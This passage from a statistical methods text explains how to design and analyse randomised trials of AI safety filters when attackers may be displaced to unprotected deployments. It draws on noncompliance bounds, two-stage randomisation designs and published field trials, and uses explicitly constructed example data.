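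We cannot tell from the data which of these is right. Kang and Keele prove that no estimator can separate the parts without bias, because that would require knowing each unit's type. But they derive bounds for trials in which controls cannot get the treatment, assuming that treatment never harms the person treated or anyone else. If 80% of an assigned organisation's installations run the filter and the ratio is −4 points, the effect on compliers lies between −4 and 0 points.

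These bounds exclude zero only if the ratio, written as a proportion, is larger than the number of never-takers divided by the number of compliers, which is 0.25 here, so they will hardly ever exclude zero for rare incidents. The no-harm assumption is plausible for deworming tablets, but displacement violates it. If attackers raised the never-takers' rate by 1 point, the effect on compliers would be −4.25, which is outside the bounds.

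### Randomising the share that gets the safeguard

To measure spillover, the developer has to vary how many deployments around a control run the safeguard. Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran set out a design for this in 2008, which *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes for infectious diseases. It randomises twice:

1. Assign each cluster at random to a high or a low share.
2. Within each cluster, assign that share of the deployments to the safeguard at random.

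Suppose the shares are 20% and 60%, nobody crosses over, and half of the prevented incidents still move to controls in the same cluster.

| Constructed data | Assigned deployments | Controls | All deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-share clusters (20% assigned) | 5% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| High-share clusters (60% assigned) | 5% | 12.0% | 7.8% |

The developer can now estimate several effects:

- The direct effect compares assigned deployments with controls in clusters with the same share. It is −4.5 points at the low share and −7.0 at the high one.
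- The spillover effect compares controls in high-share clusters with controls in low-share clusters, which gives +2.5 points.
- The total effect compares assigned deployments in high-share clusters with controls in low-share ones. It is −4.5 points, the sum of −7.0 and +2.5.
- The overall effect compares everyone in high-share clusters with everyone in low-share ones, which gives −0.8 points.

A trial that assigned the safeguard to a random 60% of deployments, without varying that share, would produce only the −7.0 estimate. A developer might conclude from it that raising coverage from 20% to 60% lowers the average rate by 2.8 points, when the real reduction is 0.8 points.

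The developer cannot tell from these two shares what a full rollout would do. A straight line through 8.6% and 7.8% predicts a rate of 7% when everyone has the filter. The rate would be 5% if attackers then had nowhere to go, but if they moved to other companies' systems, the remaining 2 points would be incidents there. The developer therefore also needs some clusters with no safeguard and some with full coverage. A trial of health advice to families in Honduras, *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, randomised villages to a dosage before it randomised households. Its total effect compares treated households with those in control villages.

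The design needs a lot of data. With 10,000 deployments in 100 equal clusters, half the clusters at each share, and a correlation of 0.02 within clusters, the standard error of the spillover effect would be about 1.2 points, so the trial would have only about an even chance of detecting an effect of +2.5 points. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* notes that such trials are "rarely conducted or justified".

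### When uptake depends on the neighbours

Other people's assignments can also change what a deployment runs. An administrator in the control arm may hear about the filter from a colleague who was assigned it, and install it. *Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Vazquez-Bare, 2020) derives the resulting strata when units come in pairs, such as two installations in one organisation. Each installation has four potential responses, one for every combination of its own and its partner's assignment, so there are 16 possible types. These fall to five under a stronger version of monotonicity, which requires that neither assignment makes an installation less likely to run the filter and that its own assignment matters at least as much as its partner's.

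Suppose 10% of installations run the filter when neither they nor their partners are assigned it, 18% when only their partners are, 74% when only they are, and 80% when both are. Subtracting each figure from the next gives stratum shares of 8%, 56% and 6%.

| Type | Runs the safeguard if | Share (constructed data) |
|---|---|---|
| Always-taker | In every case | 10% |
| Social-interaction complier | Either installation is assigned it | 8% |
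| Complier | It is assigned the safeguard itself | 56% |
| Group complier | Both are assigned it | 6% |
| Never-taker | In no case | 20% |

An analyst who overlooked the pairs would get a different complier share from each design. If whole pairs are randomised, uptake is 80% in the assigned arm and 10% in the control arm, a difference of 70 percentage points. If each installation is randomised separately, average uptake is 77% and 14%, a difference of 63 points. Both exceed the 56% of installations that respond only to their own assignment.

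The ratio is also no longer a weighted average of the effects. When the partner is a control, assigning the filter to an installation changes whether that installation runs it in 64% of cases and whether its partner does in 8%. If running the filter lowered an installation's own incident rate and its partner's by 4 points each, the ratio would be −4 × 0.72 / 0.64 = −4.5 points, larger than either effect. Vazquez-Bare proves that the weights generally add up to more than one. If controls cannot obtain the safeguard, however, the trial can identify the direct effect on compliers and the spillover onto units whose partners are compliers. In a trial with spillover, blocking leakage therefore has a benefit beyond reducing the required sample size.

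In larger groups, the strata depend on the share of deployments assigned to the filter. If a trial assigns half of deployments to it, the bound on own-filter compliers may describe a group whose membership changes once the developer offers the filter to everybody.

*Causal Inference with Interference and Noncompliance in Two-Stage Randomized Experiments* (Imai, Jiang and Malani, 2021) extends the two-stage design to this situation. Within clusters with the same share, it divides the direct effect on outcomes by the direct effect on uptake. Besides monotonicity and the exclusion restriction, this requires that when a unit's assignment does not change what the unit runs, the assignment also does not affect the unit's outcome by changing what others run. This condition fails if a never-taker forwards the invitation to a colleague, the colleague installs the filter, and the colleague's attackers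 turn to the never-taker.

Their application is an Indian trial of hospital insurance, with 10,879 households in 435 villages. Half the villages offered nearly free enrolment to 80% of households and the other half to 40%. In *Causal Inference with Interference and Noncompliance in Two-Stage Randomized Controlled Trials* (2019), the slides for a talk on the work, Imai, Jiang and Malani report that enrolment among households with the offer was 8.6 percentage points higher in the high-share villages (standard error 5.3). Insurance raised compliers' hospital spending by about 1,980 rupees in the low-share villages and lowered it by about 1,650 in the high-share ones. Each estimate is less than two standard errors from zero, but the difference between them is slightly more than two. This is suggestive evidence that the effect of insurance depends on how many neighbours are offered it. A trial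 with a single share would have produced only one of these estimates.

Imai and colleagues also define a spillover effect for compliers, the units that take up the treatment only when the share is high. They divide the change in outcomes between high-share and low-share clusters by the change in uptake. This ratio is unsuitable for studying displacement because it attributes the whole change in incidents to deployments that changed what they run. Displaced attacks hit controls that have changed nothing, so the relevant measure is the undivided difference between controls in high-share and low-share clusters.

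*Identification and Estimation of Causal Mechanisms in Clustered Encouragement Designs* (Forastiere, Mealli and Vanderweele, 2016) uses principal strata to separate the effect of people's own uptake from other effects in a trial that randomises only clusters. Assignment does not change the uptake of always-takers and never-takers, so any effect on them must come through their neighbours or through other changes in behaviour. The analyst then assumes that compliers respond to those influences in a similar way, and attributes the rest of the effect on compliers to their own uptake. Applied to a Zambian programme that lent farmers money for bed nets, the method showed no evidence that greater coverage nearby reduced malaria.

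The trial had little chance of finding any. In a thesis with the same title, Forastiere explains that each settlement had about 250 households and that the study enrolled 11 of them. Even if all 11 had bought nets, the programme would have added nets to only about 4% of a settlement's households.

### Is spillover a minor correction?

Researchers who treat spillover as minor can cite trials such as the one in *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness of a USAID Workforce* (2020), where researchers varied the share of each village receiving cash grants or job training. They found no significant spillover on the main outcomes, and the estimates had no consistent sign. But Imai and colleagues write that in the social sciences "interference is the rule rather than the exception".

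People blocked by a safeguard may turn to a deployment that does not run it. Development programmes are a poor guide to this effect, because malaria and poverty do not deliberately seek out the least protected household. A trial that randomises single deployments is much less trustworthy for fraud or for people seeking help with weapons than for accidental incidents. It should do well when, for example, a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in answer to an innocent question, because preventing that incident does not send the user looking for another chatbot that will make the same mistake.

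The developer can calculate how much displacement would change its decision. With arms of equal size, if a proportion m of the prevented incidents moves to the controls, the effect measured in the trial is (1 + m) times the effect of a full rollout. The main constructed trial gave an ITT effect of −3.55 points, and the developer wanted at least 2.5 fewer incidents per 100 deployments. Since 3.55 / 2.5 = 1.42, the filter meets that threshold unless more than 42% of the prevented incidents moved to the controls. If a blocklist also protects controls, the trial understates the filter's effect, so accounting for this could overturn a decision to withdraw the filter but can only strengthen a decision to keep it.

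The unit-level trial is inadequate for a partial rollout whenever displacement is likely, because customers left without the filter have extra incidents, which the trial counts as evidence in the filter's favour. A rollout in monthly stages would give some warning. In the displacement example, with a quarter of deployments added each month, the incident rate among those still waiting would be 9.7%, then 11%, then 15%. A new attack method could cause the same rise, so the developer would also need to compare these rates with those in clusters where the rollout had not begun.
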